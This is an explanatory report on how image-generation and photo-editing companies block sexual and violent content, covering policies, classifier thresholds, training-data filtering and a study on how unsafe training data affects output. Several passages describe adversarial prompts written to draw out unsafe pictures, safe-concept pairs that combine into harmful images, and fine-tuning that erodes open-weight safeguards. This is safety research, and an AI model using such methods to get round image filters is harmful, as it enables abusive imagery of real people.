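# How image-generation and photo-editing companies filter violent and sexual content

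## What image companies try to block, and where they can block it

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. An AI photo editor changes a photograph that the user uploads, following the user's instructions. Most companies that offer these tools try to block sexual and violent pictures, though they disagree about which pictures should count. Their safeguards range from filtering the images used to train a model to suspending users who request prohibited pictures.

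### How a generator makes a picture

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Each picture used to train MAI-Image-2.6, a generator released in August 2026, had a detailed description, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026). The pictures covered everyday objects, natural scenes, people and abstract concepts.

During training, software mixes a picture with random noise, which looks like the static on an old television. The amount varies from a little to so much that hardly anything of the picture remains. The model receives the noisy version and the caption, and estimates the direction of the clean picture. In rectified flow, a common form of the method, the mixture is z = (1 − t)x + tn, where x is the picture, n is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The model uses z, t and the caption to estimate n − x, the direction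 from picture to noise. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true direction. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small generator this way, using 100,000 rounds of adjustment with 256 pictures in each.

To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise. It estimates which direction leads away from the noise, takes a small step that way, and repeats the process until a clean image is left. The prompt guides every step. The image-making part cannot use words directly, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. Developers often use an existing encoder. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, left theirs unchanged while training the rest of the model.

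The model learns what blood looks like the same way it learns what a bicycle looks like, and this procedure doesn't give it a list of things it must not draw. It can also combine things it learned separately into scenes that were in none of its training pictures. Microsoft filters its training data but still assumes that an image generator can produce harmful pictures when a user asks for them.

Editing models accept an image along with the text. MAI-Image-2.6, for example, can remove or replace objects, change their attributes, or fill in a region to match its surroundings (inpainting), while leaving the rest of the composition unchanged. Editing carries a different risk because the user supplies the face. A text-only generator can't easily depict a private person who hardly appears in its training data, but an editor needs only a photograph. The result can be a sexual picture of someone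 who never agreed to it, even when the photograph and the wording of the request are each harmless.

### What companies try to keep out

The usual label, NSFW ("not safe for work"), is too vague to build a filter on, so companies divide the material into narrower categories. Explicit sexual content is the clearest of these. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list pornography, graphic sexual acts, and sexual body parts shown in an explicit manner. Nudity is different, since a life drawing or a medical illustration can show a naked body without being sexual. LlavaGuard, the safety classifier Friedrich and colleagues used to label their training images, has one category for sexual content and another for nudity. Suggestive images are the hardest to define, because the people in them may be fully dressed and the pose or framing is what makes the image suggestive. Midjourney's *Community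 Guidelines* prohibit "sexualized imagery" in general and also specifically mention people in showers and on toilets.

Violent content divides roughly into gore, meaning visible injury, and graphic violence, meaning the act itself. Companies do not always separate the two. Midjourney's definition of gore includes severed limbs and blood, but also images of someone being shot or bombed. Google sets limits by degree, barring "excessive" blood and "gratuitous" violence whether the scene is real or fictional.

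Non-consensual intimate images need their own category because what is wrong with them may not be visible. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, whose policies now carry the name SpaceXSI, defines them in *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) as real or AI-made pictures that show an identifiable person in an intimate or sexual context without that person's consent. A picture that a company would accept of an invented adult can be abuse when it shows a real one, and no program can tell from the image whether that person consented. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) raises a similar difficulty with age, which a program has to estimate from appearance when the person in the picture does not exist.

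CSAM is illegal to make or hold in most countries, so companies cannot legally allow it there. For most of the other categories, the choice is largely the company's own. A picture of two invented adults having sex is lawful in many countries, as is a gory still for a horror film. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) partly reflects this difference. It lists CSAM and non-consensual intimate images under a heading on dangerous or illegal activities, and pornography and violence later in a separate clause. The legal boundary is not always clear, however. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures to update their CSAM definitions to cover synthetic and digitally altered images, because many of the statutes predate such images.

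Companies set different limits on violent and sexual content, so one might block a request that another allows, such as a painting of a First World War field hospital with blood soaking through the bandages.

Midjourney's guidelines prohibit violent and sexual content, including images of blood, with no exception for art, news or history. They apply to both private and public images.

OpenAI would probably allow the painting. Sexual content involving minors is the only kind of content that OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits without exception. It classes erotica and extreme gore as "sensitive", and the model may produce them, in pictures as well as text, where a scientific, historical, news or artistic context makes them appropriate. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic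 grounds. Such rules suit the history teacher better than Midjourney's do, but they are harder to enforce because a filter has to assess a picture's purpose as well as its content.

The third policy is much looser. The Acceptable Use Policy that took effect in August (SpaceXSI, 2026) has no general clause against adult content or gore. Elon Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The policy does forbid sexualizing children, undressing real people, and depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the company had to restrict Grok in January 2026 after a global backlash over edited images that undressed women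 and children.

These limits also change. In the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica and gore while still strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI had postponed its planned adult mode for ChatGPT several times and had no launch date for it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Where a company can step in

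A hosted service is one that users reach only through the maker's servers. The maker can intervene at six points, which always come in the same order.

The earliest place companies can block content is the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that help keep explicit material out of this data. Filtering at this stage affects every future user, and it cannot take anyone's purpose into account because it happens before anyone makes a request.

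The next place to block content is the model itself. A developer can train a finished model further to suppress a particular concept, which takes far less compute than training a new one, or pair the model with a text encoder that has had its own safety training.

Companies can block content at the remaining four places only when somebody is using the service. Before a request reaches OpenAI's image model, a large language model checks the wording against the company's policy and can refuse the request. If the user has uploaded a photograph, a second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the photograph and the prompt together. This is meant to catch harmful edits in which the photograph and the prompt each look acceptable on their own. The same system checks the finished image before the user sees it.

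Only the check on the finished image examines the picture itself, and it is needed even when users follow the rules. Midjourney warns that prompts will occasionally produce sexual or gory images nobody intended, and asks users to delete them.

The last place a company can act is the user's account. OpenAI finds offenders through automated classifiers, blocklists, reports from other users, human reviewers, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The company can then issue a warning, limit the account or close it, and the user can appeal. Since November 2026, a ChatGPT user who asks for material that sexualizes children loses access for 24 hours, and repeat offenders risk permanent removal, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*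 (2026). An account penalty comes too late to stop the first attempt, but it can stop a person from retrying until something gets past the filters. Midjourney tells its users that an input is not necessarily allowed just because its automatic block lets it through.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A company that releases a model this way gives up the ability to block images at the last four places, because the checks on requests, uploads and finished images are separate programs on the company's own machines, and a person who runs the model at home has no account to suspend. The company can publish a checking program along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Another business that hosts the model can add checks under its own rules.

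The first two safeguards stay with the model's files because they shaped its weights, but further training can weaken them. Friedrich and colleagues took a generator trained only on images that LlavaGuard had not flagged, and trained it further on a small set of safe, real images. The share of its pictures that counted as unsafe rose by 8.7 percentage points. Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial, meaning they were written to draw out unsafe pictures, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But people routinely train open-weight models further on harmless pictures, and in this test doing so removed part of the protection without anyone intending it.

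### How to count what a check catches

Many of these safeguards depend on a classifier, a model that scores how likely an image or text is to belong to a category such as nudity. The company chooses a threshold, and the system removes or blocks whatever scores above it. A classifier's recall is the share of unwanted items that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted. A false positive is an acceptable item that it flags by mistake.

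The table uses invented numbers. A classifier scores 10,000 images from 0 to 1, and 100 of the images are truly unwanted.

| Threshold | Unwanted images caught | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 380 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 45% | 90% |

Raising the threshold blocks fewer acceptable images but lets more unwanted ones through. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A company cleaning a training set of many millions of images may be content with the top row, since it would lose only some usable pictures. If it used the same row to check finished images, four out of five blocked pictures would be acceptable ones that users were waiting for.

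Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted images are. Suppose they make up 1 in 10,000 images instead of 1 in 100. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier still catches 80% of them and still flags about 0.8% of the acceptable images, but precision falls from 50% to about 1% because there are far fewer unwanted images to catch. The number of acceptable images wrongly blocked also grows with volume. Users of OpenAI's image tools create more than 3 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), so a check that wrongly flagged one acceptable image in a thousand would block about 3 million a week.

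Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so a company needs a better classifier to reduce both. In November 2026, OpenAI released one for CSAM, built with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives reports of such material. Technopolis News reported that in early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images for human review while catching the same number of abusive ones. Precision therefore roughly doubled, with no loss of recall.

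All of these figures depend on which images a company counts as unwanted, and policies differ. A classifier might give a nude in the manner of Titian a score of 0.95 for nudity. Flagging it would be correct under Midjourney's rules but probably a false positive under OpenAI's, which leave room for art. Two companies could therefore run the same classifier on the same pictures and correctly report different precision.

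## Removing violent and sexual images from training data

A developer who wants a cleaner training set can build a classifier and run it over every image, use scores that someone else has attached to a public collection, or start from a library whose owner controls what goes in. Some unwanted images will get through with any of these methods. The number depends on the filter's recall and on how many unwanted images there were to begin with.

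### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL-E 2

OpenAI's 2022 description of the training-data filter for its image generator DALL-E 2 is still the fullest one public. OpenAI trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It wanted to exclude graphic violence and sexual content, partly because a model trained on such images might produce them in response to a harmless prompt. A person viewing one image per second without stopping would need more than three years to check each hundred million. The company therefore trained its own classifiers, reusing a method from an earlier generator, GLIDE.

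OpenAI began with a written specification of what belonged in each category, but its post does not include it. The later steps depend on that specification, because the people labelling images need to know whether a boxing match is graphic violence and whether a swimwear advertisement is sexual. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four ready-made safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million images, the share flagged ranged from 1.21% to 12.76%. Some of that gap is error, and some comes from the classifiers' different definitions.

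OpenAI then gathered a few hundred images that belonged in each category and a few hundred that did not, which was enough to train a first, poor classifier. To improve it, OpenAI used active learning, which means having people label the images that the current classifier is likely to get wrong. Labelling random images would have been slower, since most web pictures are neither violent nor sexual and even a poor classifier gets the easy ones right. OpenAI selected images in two ways, one for each kind of mistake.

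To reduce false positives, OpenAI gave its labellers images that the current classifier had flagged. It first set the threshold so that the classifier caught nearly 100% of the unwanted images but also flagged many harmless ones. For example, if a batch of a million images contained 10,000 sexual ones, the classifier might flag 110,000 images, of which about 100,000 would be harmless, such as pictures of beach volleyball players or skin-coloured sand dunes. The labellers marked these as acceptable, OpenAI retrained the classifier with the new labels, and the next version made fewer such mistakes. This method also limited the labellers' exposure to unwanted images, since most of the pictures they saw were harmless. But it could not reveal which unwanted images the classifier was missing, because the labellers saw only what it had flagged.

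OpenAI looked for the classifier's blind spots using images that people had already labelled. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled set, and tested each version on the part it had not trained on. This is called cross-validation. A classifier usually does well on pictures it has trained on, so testing it on those would hide its weaknesses. OpenAI then took the violent or sexual images that the versions tended to classify as harmless and searched its unlabelled collection for their nearest neighbours. In such a search, a model turns every image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike, and the software returns the images whose lists are closest. If the classifier kept missing grainy black-and-white nudes, for instance, the search would find more of them for people to label, and the next version would have enough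 examples to learn from. This reduces false negatives, the unwanted images that a classifier lets through. OpenAI had enough computing power to finish the active-learning step in minutes.

The neighbour search starts from unwanted images that somebody has already labelled, so it is unlikely to find kinds of violence that are missing from the labelled set.

Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset, with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It chose to risk removing too much rather than too little because a developer can train the model on more data later, but it is much harder to make a model forget what it has already learned.

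The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy, and OpenAI thought better filters might be able to keep them. It had tuned the filters to maximise recall, the share of violating images they caught, but gave no figure for it. To test the filters, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. It reported that the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but also depicted women less often for some prompts.

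### Scores attached to public web data

Few developers can train hundreds of classifiers, but those who use public data may not need to. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. Each entry has a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to be "not safe for work" (NSFW). LAION tagged potentially offensive images instead of removing them, partly to encourage research on curating datasets. People who download the data choose the score above which they discard images.

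The classifier behind the score, LAION's *CLIP-based NSFW Detector* (2022), is small and needs little computing power. Its input is a list of 768 numbers that summarize the picture, rather than the picture itself. These numbers come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LAION computed them for the whole dataset in about a week on 32 graphics processors and also used them for its search tool, so scoring the images took little extra work.

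LAION also reduced the labelling needed to train its NSFW detector. According to the paper's *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, the team searched an older dataset for images that CLIP placed close to certain keywords. It sorted the results into "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy", and counted the last three as NSFW. With some additions from art collections, this produced over 682,000 training images. An early version of the detector caught 96.45% of the NSFW images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. LAION later replaced it with the CLIP-based version.

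LAION ran a separate classifier, Q16, to detect violence, which none of the five categories covers. Q16 screens for a broad range of disturbing content, including weapons and murder, and can also flag Halloween costumes, films, games and comics.

LAION gave mixed advice about how far to trust its tags. In the main paper, Schuhmann and colleagues warned developers not to rely on them for a "truly safe, 'production-ready' subset", and recommended the dataset for academic research only. But in the appendix, they wrote that the tags filtered out "almost all the unsafe results" in LAION's search tool, and concluded that a generator trained on the data should not turn out unexpectedly unsafe.

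Stability AI, which sponsored the dataset with the AI company Hugging Face, used the score for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight generator it released in late 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative, meaning that an image could go into the training set only if the detector rated it fairly certain to be safe. The card also warns that LAION-5B contains violent material but mentions no safety filter other than the NSFW detector, so most of the violent pictures presumably stayed in. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, was mainly worried about child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

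A few weeks later, Stability AI loosened the filter. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the cut-off for version 2.1 as 0.98, which removes an image only if the detector is almost certain that it is explicit. The company took the base version of 2.0, already trained for 1.4 million steps, and trained it for another 220,000 on the more loosely filtered data. It trained a higher-resolution version for 55,000 further steps at the old cut-off and then 155,000 at the new one.

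Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the strict filter had removed a large share of the pictures of people, and that users had complained about the results. This fits OpenAI's argument for favouring recall, since Stability AI could restore what it had removed with a fairly short round of extra training. The training-data paragraph in the 2.1 model card still gives the old cut-off of 0.1, and Microsoft's catalogue listing of the model repeats it.

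Developers still use these scores. In October 2026, Ziv and Sharif reported in *Haste Makes Waste?* that they had used them to prepare data for a faster version of the image generator FLUX. They took images from LAION-Pop, a small, high-resolution subset of LAION-5B, and kept those that scored below 0.2, a threshold they considered conservative. Over 90% of the images passed. They had to choose the threshold themselves and said that the makers of image generators usually do not disclose details of their training data. NVIDIA's software for preparing training sets includes the same LAION detector under the name *NSFW Classifier*.

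*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the detector on images found by searching LAION-5B for unsafe terms and then labelled by hand. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 0.783 for sexual images. A detector with 78% precision and 78% recall would get about the same score. LAION's own test of the earlier version suggests much better performance. The images may explain part of the difference, because a search for unsafe terms brings up many borderline pictures. The labellers agreed only moderately about what was unsafe.

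On AI-generated images, the detector's F1 for sexual content fell to 0.678. Qu and colleagues traced part of the drop to artistic style. They used an image generator to turn unsafe photographs into oil paintings. As the style grew stronger, classifiers trained on real-world images recognised fewer of the pictures as unsafe. The test was small, with 17 photographs and their variations, but the problem it points to is likely to grow as AI-generated pictures become more common in training sets.

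The best classifier in the comparison was GPT-4V, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, which scored 0.866 for sexual content on the real-world images. But it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes to check 1,000 images. At that rate, a billion images would cost $20 million and take 95 years, unless many copies of the model ran at once. Developers have therefore settled for small classifiers for jobs of this size.

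Small classifiers can catch more explicit images when combined. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), at the company Jasper, used three NSFW detectors for *MONET*, an open dataset of 103.8 million images drawn largely from LAION-5B and a similar collection called COYO. They removed an image if any detector flagged it. If each detector missed 10% of explicit images, and the misses were unrelated, one explicit image in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, detectors miss some of the same images, so the gain is smaller. Combining detectors this way also removes more acceptable images, because a false positive from any one of them is enough.

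Aubin and colleagues started with more than 2.8 billion web images. Before running any safety checks, they discarded small or unattractive pictures from the two largest sources, which left about 91 million from those two. Adding other collections and removing duplicates brought the pool to 121.1 million images. The three detectors removed 1.19 million of these. The team removed another 1.29 million that were missing from the safer of two revised versions of the dataset that LAION (2024) issued after researchers found links to suspected CSAM in the original. Together the two steps removed 2.1% of the pool. OpenAI removed 5%, but it was also looking for violence and began with different images, so the lower figure doesn't show that Aubin and colleagues' filter was more lenient.

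The team set its own detector's threshold by hand, and the images just above it were only mildly unsafe. It used the makers' recommended threshold for the second detector, and the images just above that one were often harmless sculptures and paintings. Detectors also miss unsafe art, as Qu and colleagues found that painted nudes often escaped detection. The third detector gives only a yes or no, so the team had no threshold to adjust, and many of the images it rejected were not clearly unsafe.

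As a last check, Aubin and colleagues looked by hand at the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known NSFW images and found nothing more to remove. That is mildly reassuring, but like OpenAI's neighbour search, this check can only find images resembling ones the team already knew about.

A filter that scores only the image ignores the caption, which the generator also learns from. For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over 12.8 million captions from the English part of LAION-5B. They found traces of hateful and aggressive text even after strict filtering by image score. An ordinary photograph of a woman can pass the image filter with a degrading caption attached, and a generator trained on the pair may learn to associate the two.

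### How many explicit images get through

A filter with 90% or 95% recall still leaves many explicit images in a very large dataset. Suppose a dataset has a billion images, of which 3%, or 30 million, are explicit. The 3% is the share of LAION-5B that LAION's detector flagged, so it is only a rough estimate of the true share. For simplicity, the table assumes that the filter removes no acceptable images.

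| Recall | Explicit images removed | Explicit images left | Share of the remaining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 million | 6 million | 1 in 160 |
| 90% | 27 million | 3 million | 1 in 320 |
| 96.45% | 28.9 million | 1.07 million | 1 in 910 |
| 99% | 29.7 million | 300,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 99.9% | 29.97 million | 30,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

At the recall LAION reported for its early detector, shown in the middle row, over a million explicit images remain in the set. Raising recall from 90% to 99% removes only a tenth more explicit images, but it cuts the number left behind by a factor of ten. This makes OpenAI's willingness to discard so many acceptable pictures easier to understand.

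Filtering with high recall also removes acceptable images. If the early detector wrongly flagged 7.96% of the 970 million acceptable images, the developer would lose 77 million of them, more than twice the number of explicit images in the whole set. The error rate is probably lower for ordinary web pictures. A detector that wrongly flagged 7.96% of acceptable images would have flagged at least around 8% of LAION-5B, but the actual figure was 3%. Half of the safe images in LAION's test were drawings, which may be harder to judge than the product and holiday photographs common on the web.

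The explicit images that a classifier misses tend to resemble one another. A classifier gives nearly the same score to every copy of a picture, so if it misses one copy, it will probably miss the rest. Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up nearly 30% of the English part of LAION-5B. A classifier can also miss whole kinds of picture, as the oil paintings suggest. It could have 99% recall overall and still miss most of the explicit images in one style.

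A developer who filters only with LAION's NSFW score will miss nearly all violent images, except those that are also sexual, because the score doesn't measure violence. Adding the Q16 classifier would help, but in tests by Qu and colleagues its F1 score for violent images from LAION-5B was 0.693, lower than the NSFW detector's score for sexual images.

### Licensed libraries

A developer can also let fewer explicit images through the filter by starting with a collection that contains fewer of them. If only 0.1% of the billion images were explicit, a filter with 90% recall would miss 100,000 instead of 3 million. A stock-photo library is a plausible source, since it mostly holds pictures that people hope to sell to businesses.

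Adobe trains Firefly, the family of image models behind some of the AI features in Photoshop and its other programs, on licensed pictures, such as those in its Adobe Stock library, and on public-domain pictures whose copyright has expired. It does not collect training images from the web or use its customers' own work. Contributors to Adobe Stock submit their pictures under a licence and must follow the library's guidelines, and people can report pictures that break them. Images taken from random web pages for a dataset like LAION-5B go through no comparable process.

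When Adobe calls Firefly "commercially safe", it chiefly means that the output should not infringe anyone's copyright. Adobe mentions safeguards "prior to training" but does not explain them or say how much nudity or gore the training set contains. Properly licensed images can still be violent or sexual, and the public domain includes centuries of paintings of nudes, martyrdoms and battles.

Filtering for usage rights can remove images that a filter for violent and sexual content would keep. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images from *MONET* because the links contained the names of stock-photo providers and similar sources that might restrict their use. Those images were presumably among the least violent or sexual in the collection.

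A model trained on licensed images can still depend partly on scraped ones. About 5% of the images that Adobe used to train Firefly were AI-generated, according to Futurum Group's *Incorporating Generated Images into Adobe's Firefly Model*. Contributors had made them with other companies' generators and submitted them to Adobe Stock, which allowed this. Several of those companies had trained their generators on pictures from across the internet, so Firefly indirectly learned a little from web data. Adobe Stock's rules applied to these pictures too, and nothing suggests that they were more explicit than the rest.

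Besides relying on the library, Adobe applies safeguards to prompts, during generation and to finished images. It says it may also offer other companies' models inside its applications. Its promises about Firefly's training data do not cover those models, so a user who switches to one loses whatever protection the library provided.

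## How much filtering the training data changes what a model produces

Filtering out a few percent of the training images could have a large effect on what a model draws, or almost none. Comparing different companies' models can't isolate that effect, because the models also differ in design, size and training. OpenAI avoided this problem by training two copies of GLIDE, but it described the difference only in general terms. Friedrich and colleagues have since measured the difference.

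### How the experiment worked

The team trained a generator with 1.2 billion weights from scratch on each of seven sets of images, keeping everything else the same. The first author's affiliations include Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators and supplied computing for the study.

The 7.94 million images came from three public collections of pictures people made with FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 of them as unsafe. Its nine categories include violence, sexual content, nudity, weapons and drugs, hate, self-harm and disasters, so "unsafe" is broader here than in most companies' policies.

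Adding unsafe images to a training set raises both their number and their share, so it is hard to tell which one affects what a model produces. The team separated the two with two comparisons. In one, it shrank the set but kept the unsafe share at 1.21%, so only the number of unsafe images fell. In the other, it put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of one million, so their number stayed the same and their share rose to 9.6%. To reach shares of 5% and 9.6% in the full-size set, it repeated the unsafe images it had.

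Each model then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 adversarial prompts for each category. LlavaGuard classified the images, and three other classifiers repeated the classification as a check.

| Images in the set (N) | Unsafe share (p) | Unsafe images (U) | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.21% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
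| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.21% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.21% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

### What the unsafe share does

The models produced more unsafe pictures as the unsafe share of the training data rose, and all four judges ranked the full-size sets in the same order. The number of unsafe training images mattered much less. Cutting the original set to one million images removed seven-eighths of the unsafe ones, but the rate of unsafe output went from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate rose to 26.2% when a set one-eighth the size contained the same 96,000 unsafe images as the original. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse than its unsafe share would predict, perhaps because those images had so little variety.

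Every model trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats. Each unsafe image appeared about three times in training with the original set, and about 26 times with the million-image set that contained all 96,000 unsafe images. A higher share of unsafe images therefore also meant that they appeared more often in total. To separate the two effects, the team trained another model for twice as long on a set with a 0.6% share. Doubling the number of appearances left the unsafe rate at around 18.4%, whereas doubling the share had added 1.6 points. This supports the team's view that the share is what matters, though it rests on a single run.

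The effect also levels off. Going from 0% to 1.21% added 4 points, and going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarized the pattern with a fitted curve:

q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here q is the percentage of unsafe pictures produced and p is the unsafe share of the training data in percent. At a share of 1.2%, the fraction equals one half, so the model shows half of the increase that unsafe training images can cause. A developer who removes half the unsafe images from a set with a very high unsafe share will therefore see little benefit. But the filter doesn't have to be perfect. A filter with 90% recall would cut the unsafe share of the original set to about 0.12%, where the curve gives an output rate of 17.3%, within a percentage point of the fully filtered model's rate. This estimate is rough because the team trained no models at shares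 between 0% and 0.6%.

Filtering made no difference on ordinary prompts. About 1% of the pictures were judged unsafe whatever data the model had trained on, which is roughly the judge's error rate. Filtering helped only on adversarial prompts, which are written to get an unsafe picture. The team says it cut the unsafe rate on these prompts by about 10 points, from 28.2% to 18.3%, or roughly a third. But that comparison starts from the 5% set, in which the team had deliberately raised the share of unsafe images. Compared with training on the original data, filtering cut the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, or about a fifth.

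Even this smaller effect is probably not due to chance. The team trained five copies of the model on the original data and five on the filtered data, and tested each copy five times. The copies trained on the original data had rates of unsafe output between 20.6% and 22.9%, while those trained on the filtered data had rates between 11.4% and 20.1%. The ranges do not overlap, though the filtered copies varied a good deal.

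Filtering worked much better for some kinds of picture than for others. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of all 10,000 pictures that fell into each category. Each column is for a training set with a different share of unsafe pictures.

| Category | Portion of the unsafe training images | 0% share | 1.21% share | 9.6% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
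| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Filtering the original data cut nudity in the model's output by 40% and sexual content by a quarter, but violence by only about a tenth. Across all seven training sets, nudity and sexual content followed the share of unsafe images most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a picture is hateful because of its context. The self-harm result may also be due to the small number of examples, since only about 200 of the original images showed self-harm.

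The team found no loss of quality. The filtered model had an FID of 28.1, compared with 27.9 for the original. FID measures how closely a batch of pictures resembles real photographs, and lower is better. The two models also scored nearly the same on how well their pictures matched the prompts and how much people would be expected to like them. Averages like these can miss losses that affect only certain subjects.

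### Why unsafe pictures remain after filtering

A model trained only on images that LlavaGuard had not flagged still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Because LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, the researchers trained another model using only images that all four judges considered safe, which meant discarding a further 14.7% of the set. The rate fell to 13.6%, so most of the unsafe output remained. Some of that drop could be chance, since copies trained on the ordinary filtered set differed from one another by more than 3 points.

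Another possibility was that the AI-generated training pictures were the cause. The team took real photographs from the already filtered MONET dataset, removed whatever LlavaGuard flagged, and trained a model on the remaining 1.49 million. This model did worse, at 23.1%, which is higher than even the rate for the unfiltered AI-generated set, perhaps because pictures from FLUX and Midjourney had already passed through those companies' safeguards. Switching to real photographs made a bigger difference than filtering did. The team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the experiment can't show how much filtering helps with the web images that many generators are trained on.

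In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining unsafe output largely to the text encoder. An encoder learns from its own web data before the image model's training begins, so filtering the image model's training data doesn't change what the encoder has learned. Their best evidence was that the rate of unsafe output fell by about 7 points, to 9.6%, when they used SafeCLIP, an encoder with its own safety training. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so the safety training accounts for about 5 of those points and the switch to a different kind of encoder accounts for the rest.

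In the November version, the team tested the idea more directly by finding the direction in the encoder's numbers that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, and erasing it while the model generated images. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. It should have dropped if the encoder had been carrying the problem in that simple form. The team now thinks most of the remaining unsafe images come from the model's image generator, which can combine things it learned from safe pictures into an unsafe one. For example, a model can learn most of what a naked body looks like from beach photographs.

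Image generators sometimes combine things in new ways. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained small models on simple scenes containing one to three objects, then asked them for more. One model could place up to seven objects correctly, while others failed beyond two or three. In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on the nearby pixels and on the instructions for that part. When Bradley built this property into a model that had failed, it placed nine objects correctly. A model that handles each part of a scene separately can put familiar parts together in an unfamiliar arrangement, and a filter that examines whole training images cannot prevent that.

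The clearest evidence so far that a model can combine harmless things into a harmful picture comes from finished models. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 generators with about 20,000 prompts, built from 51 pairs of things that are harmless separately but suggest something harmful together. FLUX.1 drew both things over 99% of the time, and avoided an unsafe result in fewer than 2% of cases. However, only 5 of the pairs were sexual and 12 violent, and many of the pictures were harmful because of what they implied. No one outside the company knows whether FLUX.1's training data included similar pictures. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can produce realistic gore without training on any.

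Friedrich and colleagues reached their explanation mostly by ruling out others, and classifier errors are another possible explanation. The three other classifiers rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the filtered model's pictures unsafe. LlavaGuard also flagged about a third of that model's pictures when it was a quarter of the way through training, but only 16% at the end. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better at drawing unsafe scenes than a finished one, so LlavaGuard probably flagged some pictures because they were malformed. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) had people check 250 images that LlavaGuard and a nudity detector had judged together. The two programs had wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. If LlavaGuard alone wrongly flagged safe images at a similar rate on adversarial prompts, much of the remaining 13.6% would be false positives. The comparisons between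 training sets would still hold, since the same classifier scored every model.

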